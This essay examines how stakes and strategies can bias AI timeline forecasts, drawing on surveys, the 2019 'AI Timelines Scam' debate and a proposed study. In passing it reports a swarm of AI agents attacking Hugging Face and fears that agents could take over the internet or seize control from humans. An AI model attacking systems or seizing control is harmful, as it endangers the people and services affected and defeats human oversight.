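# AI timeline forecasts made by people with a strategy to promote: how to detect and correct for bias

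## AI timelines, and five ways a forecast can come to match a strategy

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of capability or effect on the world. The level is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all intellectual work as well as people. Researchers, company executives, investors, campaigners and professional forecasters all publish timelines, and governments and companies use them to decide how fast to build, what to regulate and how soon to prepare. Many of these forecasters also favour a strategy, such as racing ahead of rivals, pausing development, restricting chip exports or regulating lightly, and their forecasts often make that strategy look right. Sometimes this is because of bias, and sometimes it is only because people favour the strategy that follows from what they believe.

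A timeline works best as a set of probabilities over dates, because a single year hides how unsure the forecaster is. The year people quote is usually the median, the date by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance that the event has happened. A median can mislead when it assumes that the event will happen. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a standing panel that answered in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Shortening this to "AGI by 2050" would overstate the forecast, because someone who held all these views would give AGI only a 40% chance by then (half of 80%) and would not pass 50% until the later 2050s.

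Forecasters also disagree about which event they are predicting. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, but doesn't specify which work counts or how much of it is "most". The Forecasting Research Institute's more precise test requires a publicly available commercial system to beat a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models largely drafted and staff checked, adds that some people forecast when a capability first exists, others when companies deploy it widely, and others when it changes the economy. One person can therefore predict AGI by 2030 and another no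 major effect on jobs until 2045, and both can be right. Forecasts also vary with the wording of the question. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

### Where forecasts stand in late 2026

Current forecasts for something like AGI run from 2027 to the middle of the century. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has one of the earliest. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. The term means roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gives a 35% to 65%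 chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that the head of Google DeepMind expects AI to reach human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities in two to three years. Ege Erdil, a researcher at the same company, expects a longer wait, with a median date of 2040 for full automation, according to Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. On Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, the median early in the year was about 2033, for a definition of AGI that is easier to meet than most. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave the latest of these dates, 2050, but they answered months before the evidence that led Lifland and colleagues to change their forecasts, so the experts' forecasts may already be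 out of date.

Nearly everyone's AI timelines have become shorter. Sarma and colleagues report that the Metaculus median was about 2070 in 2020, and that the median in surveys of AI researchers moved from 2060 in 2022 to 2047 a year later. Superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, expected AGI later still. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that in a 2022 tournament they gave AGI a 1% chance by 2030 and a 20.5% chance by 2050.

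### Stakes, sincere bias and strategic statements

A stake is anything a forecaster gains if others believe the forecast, such as money, influence, status or support for a policy. Forecasting is motivated when a stake shifts the date that someone states, whether or not the forecaster is aware of the shift. Suppose an executive's evidence points to 2035, but the executive announces 2029. If the executive has come to believe in 2029, that is a sincere bias. If the executive still privately believes in 2035, the announcement is a strategic statement. A frank private conversation would expose the strategic statement but not the sincere bias, because an executive who believes in 2029 would give the same date in private.

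Critics of Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, have made both kinds of charge. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) anticipated accusations that the company was using frightening scenarios as marketing, or proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The marketing charge, at least, implies statements made for effect. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) called on AI companies to slow down. Karpf's reply, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), accepts that Amodei believes what he writes, but argues that every one of his proposals benefits Anthropic, which was then preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf criticizes Amodei's policy more than his timeline, but the essay is a reminder that someone can have a large stake and be sincere.

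A stake can also bias a forecast towards a late date. A company that wants light regulation gains if legislators think dangerous systems are decades away, and so does a scholar whose reputation rests on having called AI overhyped.

### Five routes to a match

Motivated forecasting explains only some of the cases where a forecast matches a strategy. It helps to ask whether the same person would have made the same forecast if they had favoured a different strategy.

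Often a forecast matches a strategy because the forecast came first and led to the strategy. Amodei describes his own change of mind this way. He writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. Then, from about the summer of 2026, AI began to advance "drastically faster", mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. So he now wants to slow down. This is his own account, and his timeline was short well before he wanted to slow anything. After the 2025 Paris summit, Anthropic expected extremely capable AI possibly by 2026 or 2027 and concluded that democracies must keep the lead. In January 2026, Semafor reported that Amodei thought such AI could be two years away and that he asked for chip export controls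 and transparency rules. Because he kept a short timeline while supporting different strategies, it is less likely that he tailored the date to any one of them, but this does not answer Karpf's point that all the strategies suit the company.

A strategy can also shift what a forecaster sincerely believes. Much of the evidence on how far AI speeds up AI research comes from people who work at the leading companies, and Sarma and colleagues note that those people have incentives to stress AI's contribution. Lifland and colleagues use such self-reports in one of their projections and warn that the reports may be too bullish. An engineer whose employer has bet on automating research can overrate the help without lying, just by remembering the good days better than the bad ones. How large the effect is among AI engineers is unclear, but experiments show that assigning people a side can bias their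 judgement towards it.

In other cases, forecasters keep their beliefs and change only what they say publicly. Prediction markets, where people bet money on events, are supposed to discourage this, but Sarma and colleagues point out that someone with a stake in AI companies may gain more from shifting the market's price than they lose on the bet. Few people trade on questions that will take decades to settle, so a rich trader could push the odds of early AGI well above what they believe. Sarma and colleagues raise this as a concern about incentives and do not document a case.

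A selection effect makes a group's forecasts lean one way because of who joined it, was hired or was quoted, without changing what anyone believes or says. Amodei writes that he has spent twelve years on AI because he believes it could dramatically improve human life. Someone who expected the technology to stall would be unlikely to have done the same, so a poll of AI founders will produce early dates even if every founder is honest. Sarma and colleagues suspect the same of surveys of AI researchers, who may have entered the field because they were optimistic about it. Ten forecasts from people selected this way are much weaker evidence than ten independent ones.

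Finally, some third factor may have produced both the forecast and the strategy. A person with great trust in markets may expect the economy to absorb AI slowly and smoothly, and may also see little need for regulation, though neither view caused the other. Closeness to the technology could work in the same way. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree*, compares Amodei with Coxon, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher who accuses both companies of acting irresponsibly. The two men have opposed stakes in Anthropic's reputation. Yet on the same September weekend Amodei feared that a swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months, and Coxon expected AI's capabilities to be "quite scary" in six months to a year. The obvious common cause is that both have seen the systems from the inside. However, Coxon spoke a day after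 Amodei's essay appeared and referred to it, which makes their agreement weaker evidence.

A person's forecast can come to match their strategy in several ways at once. Lifland's group had already published proposals for pacing American AI development before August, when *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that their timelines had hardly changed, so the strategy came before their new forecast of 2027. But the biggest reason they give for the new date is an estimate by METR, a separate organisation that evaluates AI systems. They also now say that a pause or a substantial slowdown is urgent if the 2027 forecast is right, which sounds like a forecast leading to a strategy.

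### Why a match alone is weak evidence of bias

People should choose strategies based on what they expect to happen. Suppose a pause costs *C*. It prevents a loss *L* if superhuman AI would otherwise arrive before 2029, and achieves nothing if it would not. Someone who gives early arrival a probability *p* should then support the pause when *p* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently when *p* > *C*/*L*.

Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project discussed the question on Patel's podcast in November 2026. Kokotajlo thinks there is a more than 50% chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029, and he wants to slow the companies down. Erdil puts the chance at 10% to 20% and thinks it is too early to pause. If a pause would do three-tenths as much harm as the loss it might prevent, then by the formula Kokotajlo should support a pause and Erdil should wait. Even if they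 shared every value and reasoned equally well, each man's forecast would still match his strategy. If a pause would do only a twentieth as much harm as that loss, both should support it. The two men agreed on more than Patel had expected, including that the world needs a workable plan under either forecast. A scenario's planning weight, meaning how much it counts in one's decisions, can exceed its probability.

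So we should expect a match from both honest and biased forecasters. If, for illustration, 90% of honest forecasters and 95% of biased ones hold a forecast that fits their strategy, a reader who initially put the chance that a forecaster was biased at 50% would raise it only to about 51% on noticing the match. The forecaster may still be biased, but the evidence has to come from somewhere else, such as what the person says in other settings or how their earlier forecasts turned out.

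### Why AI timelines are easy to bend

There are still good reasons to be more suspicious of AI timelines than of, say, weather forecasts, which can be checked the next day. A forecaster with a stake in an AI timeline usually benefits from it before anyone can check it. AGI, on most definitions, has not arrived, so nobody has a track record in predicting it, as Sarma and colleagues point out. They cite an analysis by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 older predictions, in which the experts' dates looked no different from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed. Forecasters also tended to place AGI about 15 to 25 years ahead, whenever they were writing, though the data behind this are thin.

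A loosely defined forecast is hard to check even when its date arrives. The investor Nathan Benaich ends the predictions in the *State of AI Report 2026* with "AGI 2027", and Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, objects that the report contains no definition by which to grade it. Benaich is more careful than most forecasters in that he grades his own predictions each year, and he counted two of the previous ten as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong. But without a definition, he and his critics could look at the same systems at the end of 2027 and disagree about whether he was right.

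The evidence is also noisy, which leaves a lot of room for judgement. In August the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 in November. Less than three months later the group inferred that same factor from METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. The group's methods then gave dates for the superhuman researcher ranging from February 2027 to the middle of 2028. A forecaster with a stake could reach a preferred date within that range just by choosing among respectable methods.

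Forecasts also affect what they predict. Sarma and colleagues describe how early dates attract money and talent and make regulation seem urgent, while late ones may reduce investment or lead to complacency. Their main example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a steady pace. Chip makers adopted it as a shared schedule, and Gordon Moore later called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy. An AI company that persuades investors of an early date may likewise raise the money that brings the date closer.

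This gives people a reason to care what others believe about AGI, in addition to being right about it themselves, and it makes forecasts harder to score later. A forecast can turn out wrong because it frightened governments into acting. Lifland and colleagues' 2027 date assumes no deliberate slowdown, and in the same post they argue for one. If they persuade enough people and 2027 passes without a superhuman researcher, that alone won't show whether the date was too early or the warning worked.

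## Writing down the forecast and the strategy it serves

Before asking whether a stake has shifted a forecast, it helps to write down exactly what the forecaster predicted and what they want people to do about it. This takes a few minutes, and sometimes it turns out that two forecasters don't disagree, or that one of them never gave a forecast. A useful record has six entries:

1. The event. The forecaster may mean that the AI will exist, that companies will use it widely or that it will change the economy.
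2. The definition, in the forecaster's own words if possible. Ajeya Cotra, who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence, thinks that people who expect AGI within a year or two are disproportionately likely to mean something milder by it. Even under a single definition, Sarma and colleagues note, the framing of the question can shift survey answers by 10 to 15 years.
3. The probabilities, with any conditions attached. "Could arrive by 2028" is not a median date.
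4. The date of the statement.
5. The audience. An executive may be talking to investors, legislators or possible recruits.
6. What the speaker wants that audience to do. If the speaker hasn't said, leave this blank.

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, shows why it matters to record a forecast's probabilities and the date it was made. Its title suggests a forecast of AGI in 2027. But Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* (2025) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, saying that the group's timelines were already longer than that at publication and had since lengthened a little. By late 2025 Kokotajlo's date was about 2030, and a year later his group was forecasting a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Many other people also changed their minds more than once. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how "reasoning" models excited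 people, who hoped that training on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding, would carry over to messier work, and who then changed their minds as 2025 wore on. An advocate can quote a forecaster from whichever month suits, so an undated quotation is weak evidence.

In its November 2026 update, the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher to exist in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. The group defines such a system by comparison with the best human researchers, and the forecast is about when one exists, not when companies everywhere use it. The update was written for the group's newsletter readers, and the group wants a pause or a substantial slowdown. Anyone who leaves out the condition will misread the forecast, because the group is asking people to make that condition false.

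Critics of short timelines often give no date at all. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* quotes Nathan Witkin, a research writer at New York University, who thinks it "impossible to draw meaningful conclusions" from METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. If Witkin is right, a popular argument for short timelines fails, but it doesn't follow that AGI is far away. In *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, written in early 2025, Gary Marcus says that events have vindicated his earlier essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, which is a claim about a method rather than a date. A researcher who had often debated Marcus remarked in 2019 that Marcus was inclined to speak optimistically about AGI in the fairly near term. Someone who lists Marcus as a believer in long timelines may be attributing to him a forecast he hasn't made.

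### Doubling and halving the date

Once the record is complete, the reader can ask whether the speaker would still recommend the same strategy if the time between the statement and the median date were twice as long or half as long. For a forecast made at the end of 2026 with a median AGI date of the end of 2030, this means trying the end of 2034 and the end of 2028.

If the recommendation holds at all three dates, the speaker doesn't need the stated date to justify the strategy and has less to gain from distorting it. If the recommendation changes, the strategy depends on the date, which then deserves a closer look. This test doesn't show whether a forecaster is biased, since many sensible strategies depend on timing.

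Sarma and colleagues sort policies along similar lines. They think governments should want technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems and forums for international coordination whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Strict safety requirements in the near term make sense only if timelines are short, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs assumes they are longer. Some policies can avoid depending on a timeline by responding to an event instead of a date. For example, a safety rule could take effect once a model can help someone design a dangerous pathogen. Better unemployment insurance can likewise wait until AI displaces workers, but the legislation and administration behind it take years, so someone still has to decide when to start.

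Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note from an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives examples of strategies whose value depends on the timeline. Outreach to high school students is worth much less if AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027 than if this happens in 2035 or 2045. The same is true of supporting candidates for junior political offices, who need time to rise. Investing in today's leading AI companies, however, pays best on short timelines, because over a longer period their valuations could slump or competitors could overtake them. An investor in those companies therefore has a reason to want short timelines to be true and to want other investors to believe in them.

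The test is weak when the date is very close. After the Paris summit in February 2025, Anthropic expected extremely capable AI possibly by 2026 or 2027. Doubling the wait gives roughly 2027 to 2029, still soon enough to support nearly any urgent strategy. For forecasts like this, it is worth also multiplying the wait by five.

The head of PauseAI US, which lobbies and protests for an indefinite pause on developing the most advanced models, says that a pause passes the test. The campaigner argues that the risk has been "too high and too close" for years, and that a pause makes sense in many scenarios, including faster progress than expected. In the campaigner's view, anyone who has to change strategy with every new model has probably chosen one that is too fragile. The campaigner also thinks timelines are a poor way to persuade people, because they cause panic and invite quibbles over the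 forecast.

If this is right, PauseAI US has less reason to exaggerate how soon AGI will arrive than a group whose plan only works before 2028. But the case for a pause depends on the date more than it seems to. Under the formula in the previous section, the smaller the loss a pause would cause compared with the loss it would prevent, the further the timeline can lengthen before the recommendation changes. The campaigner's confidence depends on thinking that a pause would cause little loss compared with the catastrophe, which people who expect large benefits from AI will dispute.

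### One date, several strategies

It also helps to ask which other strategies the same date would support. The table below covers some of the main positions, several of which need brief explanation first.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University run the site AI as Normal Technology, which describes AI as transformative but not superintelligent. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* quotes them as expecting transformative economic and social effects "on the timescale of decades". Sarma and colleagues associate this kind of view with labour policies that react to changes as they appear. From the New World's *Progressive “Groups”, AI, and Diminishing Returns* opposes AI safety rules, and its argument relies on diminishing returns from making models bigger.

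There is less evidence about people who fund AI safety work. One advocate of research on enhancing human intelligence reports raising the idea with more than five of these funders, all of whom dismissed it because they believed timelines were short. This is one person's account of private conversations, and the funders might describe them differently.

Unless attributed to someone, the entries in the last two columns are inferences from each position, not statements by the people who hold it.

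| Who | Stated date | Strategy | What they gain if people believe it | Would the strategy survive a different date? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2025 | Extremely capable AI possibly by 2026 or 2027 | Democracies keep the lead | Money and political support for a leading American company | Probably, though with less urgency |
| Dario Amodei, January 2026 | Possibly two years away | Chip export controls and transparency rules | Chinese competitors fall behind | Export controls would weaken once China could make its own advanced chips |
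| Dario Amodei, September 2026 | A swarm of agents could take over the internet in 6 to 12 months | AI companies slow down | Rules that suit Anthropic, according to Karpf | Less urgent if later |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Pause or substantial slowdown | Influence for the group's existing proposals | Less urgent if later |
| PauseAI US | None; the risk is already too close | Indefinite pause | Members, and calls to Congress | Yes, according to its head |
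| Narayanan and Kapoor | Decades until transformative effects | Respond to effects as they appear | Influence for a calmer view of AI | Risky if much sooner |
| Marcus | None; doubts about deep learning | Develop methods beyond deep learning | Vindication of an essay that famous people ridiculed | Weaker if current methods reached AGI soon |
| From the New World | None; diminishing returns | Reject AI safety rules | The rules look unnecessary | Weaker if progress sped up |
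| Some safety funders | "Short" | Pass over slow projects | Their existing grants look well timed | No, if much later |

The top four rows all have short dates, yet Anthropic used a short date in 2025 to argue for staying ahead, and the AI Futures Project now uses one to argue for slowing down. A short date makes any AI strategy more urgent, but it doesn't determine whether to race or pause, because that also depends on whether rivals would slow down too, how dangerous the systems are and how much a lead is worth.

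Cotra argues in Planned Obsolescence that much of the disagreement is now about what happens after AGI. Many people who worry little about human extinction also expect AGI soon, but they think it will change the physical world slowly. Others expect automated science to produce centuries' worth of technology within months or a few years. If they are right, a six-month lead in AI could become an overwhelming military advantage, which is a reason to race. The same belief is a reason to slow down, since an extra year or two would give people time to absorb one century's technology before the next arrives. So a record of someone's timeline should include how quickly they expect the world to change after AGI.

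Long timelines can also serve the interests of those who argue for them, including companies that want light regulation and critics known for calling AI overhyped. Marcus writes that more people, including Sam Altman and Elon Musk, have ridiculed one of his essays than any other he has written, so he has a personal stake in its being right. Such interests don't make the arguments for long timelines wrong, but it would be unfair to look for them only among people who expect AGI soon.

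### Planning weight

People can build a strategy around an early date without thinking that date likely. Suppose a charity gives AGI before 2030 a 20% chance, and believes its work would do five times as much good in that case as if AGI came later. Multiplying each scenario's probability by the relative value of the work gives a planning weight of 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 for the early scenario and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for the later one. If the charity divides its effort in proportion to these weights, about 56% goes to the early scenario, although the charity still gives that scenario only a 20% chance.

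One can't infer from this budget how likely the charity thinks early AGI is without also knowing how much more useful it thinks its work would be in that case. A second charity that gives early AGI a 56% chance, and thinks its work would be equally useful either way, would have the same budget. But an outsider who sees the budget, or hears the staff talk about "planning for 2029", could easily conclude that the first charity expects AGI by then.

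A scenario with probability *p* gets more than half the effort if work in it counts more than (1 − *p*)/*p* times as much as work in the alternative. This threshold is 4 times for a 20% scenario and 9 times for a 10% one. How much more the work counts is a judgement that a stake in the strategy can also bias, so it should be recorded separately from the probability.

There are good reasons to give early scenarios extra weight. Fewer people will have had time to work on the problem, so each person's contribution matters more. Work for an early scenario can't wait a few years, as work for a late one often can. Some people also think that an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans, is more likely if AGI comes soon.

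Forethought doubts that these reasons are enough. It compares three scenarios, in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and sets aside how likely each one is. With more time, the people working on AI risk could raise more money, recruit more researchers and understand the problem better. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, which funds much of this work, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. If that growth continued for the eight years between the first two scenarios, the community would have roughly two to six times the resources.

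Forethought also estimates that, if people avoided a takeover, the future would be 30% to 50% more valuable in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, mainly because a rapid transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. It would also be 55% to 90% more valuable in the 2035 scenario than in the 2045 one, mainly because authoritarian governments would have more influence by 2045. If the 50% figure is right, cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would do as much good as cutting it by 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

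Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well meet that condition, but that funders probably don't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. For work on other problems, such as preventing AI-assisted coups, it favours scenarios more than ten years away. Forethought has published on such coups, so this conclusion suits its own research. It also describes the note's methods and conclusions as tentative. But a rough estimate is enough to show that the multiplier for short timelines can be below one. A funder who gives early AGI a 20% chance and thinks money would do half as much good if it arrives should give it a planning weight of 0.1.

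Sarma and colleagues discuss a related argument, that preparing too late for AGI would be much worse than preparing too early. They point out that this argument, taken far enough, can justify almost any spending on precautions. Premature regulation also does harm, such as favouring large companies that can afford to comply, and this harm is easy to overlook because nobody can count the innovations that never happened.

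### The 2019 dispute over "The AI Timelines Scam"

In 2019, *The AI Timelines Scam*, an essay by former AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor, argued that money and politics were pushing people towards short timelines. Optimistic entrepreneurs attract more funding than pessimistic ones, and an AI project looks more valuable if AI can succeed soon. Taylor's main example was the Human Brain Project, whose founder predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain by 2019. The project received €1.3 billion from the European Union, though many people already considered it a failure by 2013. The essay also compared fear of losing an AI race with the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when American officials overstated the Soviet arsenal and used the threat to justify building more weapons.

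The writer Scott Alexander agreed that businesses were probably too optimistic, but most of the people he knew who argued for short timelines worked at nonprofits, and many of Taylor's targets were professors. His main objection was that someone could write an equally convincing essay claiming to prove a bias towards long timelines, or towards either American political party. If you could find the same kind of evidence whether or not a claim was true, finding it shouldn't change your mind. Alexander suggested surveying AI researchers about which opinions they would feel uncomfortable expressing.

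Taylor replied that she could not honestly have written an equally strong essay about long timelines. She pointed out that courts hear arguments for both sides and still find some cases stronger than others. Even if there were also pressure towards long timelines, the pressure towards short ones would still be real.

Taylor was right that finding a second bias doesn't make the first disappear. But to show that timelines were too short overall, she needed to compare the pressures on both sides, and her essay examined only one. Other commenters described more of these pressures. One said that long timelines were the dominant view among AI researchers, many of whom feared that hype would end in another "AI winter", a period when disappointment reduces funding. Those who had lived through earlier ones had particular reason to sound cautious. Another noted that a researcher could say AGI was far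 off but narrower AI would be hugely useful, and so get most of the benefits of hype without having to answer questions about AGI's dangers. On the other side, someone pointed out that nonprofits and universities also gain from warning about a new technology, because people then come to them for guidance.

Nobody in the discussion measured how strong these pressures were, so nobody could establish which way the field was biased. Calling the whole thing a "scam" didn't help either. Alexander objected to using words like "lie" for sincere but biased reasoning, and later wrote an essay about it, *Against Lie Inflation*.

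A commenter in 2019 who worked on practical uses of deep learning worried that an inevitable backlash against the hype would take funding away from legitimate research. Six years later, the commenter wrote that they had been "way too bearish" about AI's practical and economic impact, and that the "AI boosters", whatever their incentives, had been right that people were underrating AI. This is one person's hindsight, and it concerns AI's usefulness more than the date of AGI. Taylor may well have been right that funding rewarded optimism, but a reader who dismissed the optimists for that reason would have missed how much AI was about to advance.

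## How often AI timelines match their authors' strategies

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how often people's AI timelines match their strategies. Several recent surveys have asked the same people how soon they expect advanced AI and what they want done about it, but none seems to report how closely the two answers are related. Most of the advocates compared in the previous section hold forecasts that suit their strategies, but they all argue about AI in public, and the match may be looser among little-known forecasters.

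Sarma and colleagues describe idealized positions that each pair a timeline with a policy. Someone who thinks current methods are sufficient for AGI expects it by the early 2030s, which implies urgent investment in safety. Someone who thinks deep learning will hit fundamental limits expects it in the 2050s or later, which implies avoiding excessive preparation. Sarma and colleagues say that individual experts often hold a mixture of these positions, so the pairings are not data on how often experts' timelines match their strategies.

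### Surveys that ask about both

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) comes closest to a direct test. The survey went to 1,090 people, mainly researchers with papers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 answered. Respondents chose one of four answers to when we *should* build AGI: never, eventually but not soon, soon but not as fast as possible, or as fast as possible. They weren't asked when AGI will arrive, but they rated their agreement with nine statements, and 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about.

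The pace people preferred was closely related to how dangerous they thought AI was. Those who never want AGI built gave an average rating of 1.8 to the claim that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), while those who want it soon gave 3.4. Field also found that agreement with the "too far away" statement correlated highly with other beliefs, and plotted it against preferred pace, but the text gives no coefficient for the correlation between that agreement and preferred pace.

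Even a coefficient would be hard to interpret, because the statement combines a forecast with a judgement about what deserves attention. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 would disagree with it, but so would someone who expects AGI in 2060 and thinks we should start preparing now. Because the statement is partly an opinion about policy, it would probably correlate with other policy opinions even if those were unrelated to when people expect AGI.

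One coefficient that Field does report shows how rough these measurements are. People who knew the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI would pursue subgoals such as self-preservation whatever its final goal, were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. With 111 respondents, the true figure could plausibly be between −0.05 and −0.40. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature, but people may also read that literature because they already worry about AI.

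Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, come closer to asking for a timeline. They asked people for the probability that AI progress by 2030 would be slow, moderate or rapid, where "rapid" means that AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks, and whether they supported six policies. The respondents were 401 members of the public, 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, and 38 superforecasters, according to a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute (2026). Economists on average gave slow progress 39%, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%.

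The main policy results are for whole groups, and they suggest that forecasts explain only part of which policies people support. About 57% of the public supported a federal job guarantee, compared with 14% of economists, although the two groups' forecasts of economic growth and of the share of adults in the labour force differed only modestly. The economists expected the job guarantee to raise that share more than any of the other five policies, but most still didn't support it. They must have had other reasons to object, such as its cost or their views on what governments do well.

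Karger and colleagues also broke down the variance in economists' forecasts of growth up to 2030. Disagreement about how fast AI will advance accounted for 0.3% of the total, disagreement about what AI would do to growth at a given level of capability accounted for 16%, and nearly all the rest was each economist's own uncertainty. Two economists with the same timeline can therefore expect quite different economies and have good reason to want different policies. For policies about jobs and incomes, we shouldn't expect a person's timeline to predict their strategy very well, even if everyone is honest. This may not apply to pausing or racing. None of the six policies was a pause, but one was a "Manhattan Project for AI", which would spend 0.4% of GDP a year on speeding up AI research and infrastructure. Although 56% of economists supported it, the group totals don't show whether the supporters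 were the ones who expected rapid progress.

In one survey of people who work on national security, most respondents expected AGI-like systems within a decade, yet the group favoured caution. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 practitioners, 87% of whom had worked for the US government. Of the respondents, 63% expected AGI-like systems by 2032 and 80% by 2035. As a group, they leaned towards safety over speed and would not have prioritised general-purpose, highly autonomous systems.

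Group totals can't show whether the people with short timelines are the same people who favour caution. Suppose 60% of a group have short timelines and 60% favour caution. These could be the same people, a perfect match. But the totals would be the same if everyone with a long timeline favoured caution and only a third of those with short timelines did, and the correlation would then be strongly negative.

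Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call their analysis "primarily descriptive", but they did compare each respondent's estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe with the risk that person would accept. Of those who answered both questions, 61% gave an estimate at or above their acceptable level. Someone could similarly compare each respondent's timeline with the policies they support, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say they hope others will analyse the data further. It would help if whoever does this had no connection to the Future of Life Institute's campaign on superintelligence. The Institute supported the survey and hosts a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely.

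### A study that would measure the match

A survey that correlated people's median dates with their preferred strategies could miss a match between the two, because a short timeline can lead one person to want a race and another to want a pause. If these two groups were about the same size, the correlation between early dates and wanting to slow down could be zero even though every forecast suited its author's strategy.

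A better study would let respondents decide what counts as a match. Each respondent would first give probabilities over dates for one precisely defined event, then say which strategy they would recommend if they knew the event would happen in 2028, 2032, 2040 or 2060. A respondent's forecast would match their strategy if the strategy they currently support is the one they would recommend for a date close to their own median.

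The match rate needs a baseline, because some people would recommend the same strategy for every date. The researchers could get one by shuffling the dates, so that each person's strategy is paired with someone else's median date. If 80% of strategies matched the person's own date and 65% matched someone else's, the difference of 15 percentage points would be the part of the match rate that depends on people's own forecasts. Honest reasoning from forecast to strategy could still explain some or all of that difference. To look for bias, the researchers would need to compare people with large and small stakes, and question them again later to see whether the date or the strategy changed first. Randomizing the order of the questions would also help, because people who have just called for a pause may adjust their dates to sound consistent.

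A study needs about 190 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2 at the usual 5% significance level. None of the surveys above had that many experts, although Karger and colleagues had enough respondents if you count the public. To distinguish a correlation of 0.2 among people with small stakes from one of 0.4 among people with large stakes, a study needs more than 300 people in each group.

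Field's survey also included a small experiment. Each participant read one of four texts, assigned at random, including a vivid near-future scenario from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* and a news article that didn't mention AGI. Participants' opinions hardly changed, which Field takes as a sign that experts hold stable worldviews. But only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. A larger version that recorded timelines and preferred strategies before and after the reading could show whether changing someone's timeline also changes their strategy.

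### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 predictions

Without such a study, the best indirect evidence is an old collection of published predictions. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database that two researchers at the Singularity Institute had assembled from the literature since 1950. Of its 257 predictions about AI, 95 gave some indication of when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint for ranges and the 50% date for probabilities.

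The database doesn't record what strategy anyone favoured, but it can be used to test for the influence of one personal stake. The "Maes-Garreau law", which Kevin Kelly of *Wired* named in 2007, is the claim that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from dying. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions, and only 12 of those (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. About nine would have done so by chance if the predictions had been spread evenly from thirty years before the expected death to thirty years after it. The data therefore don't support the law, although they don't rule out that a few people reasoned this way.

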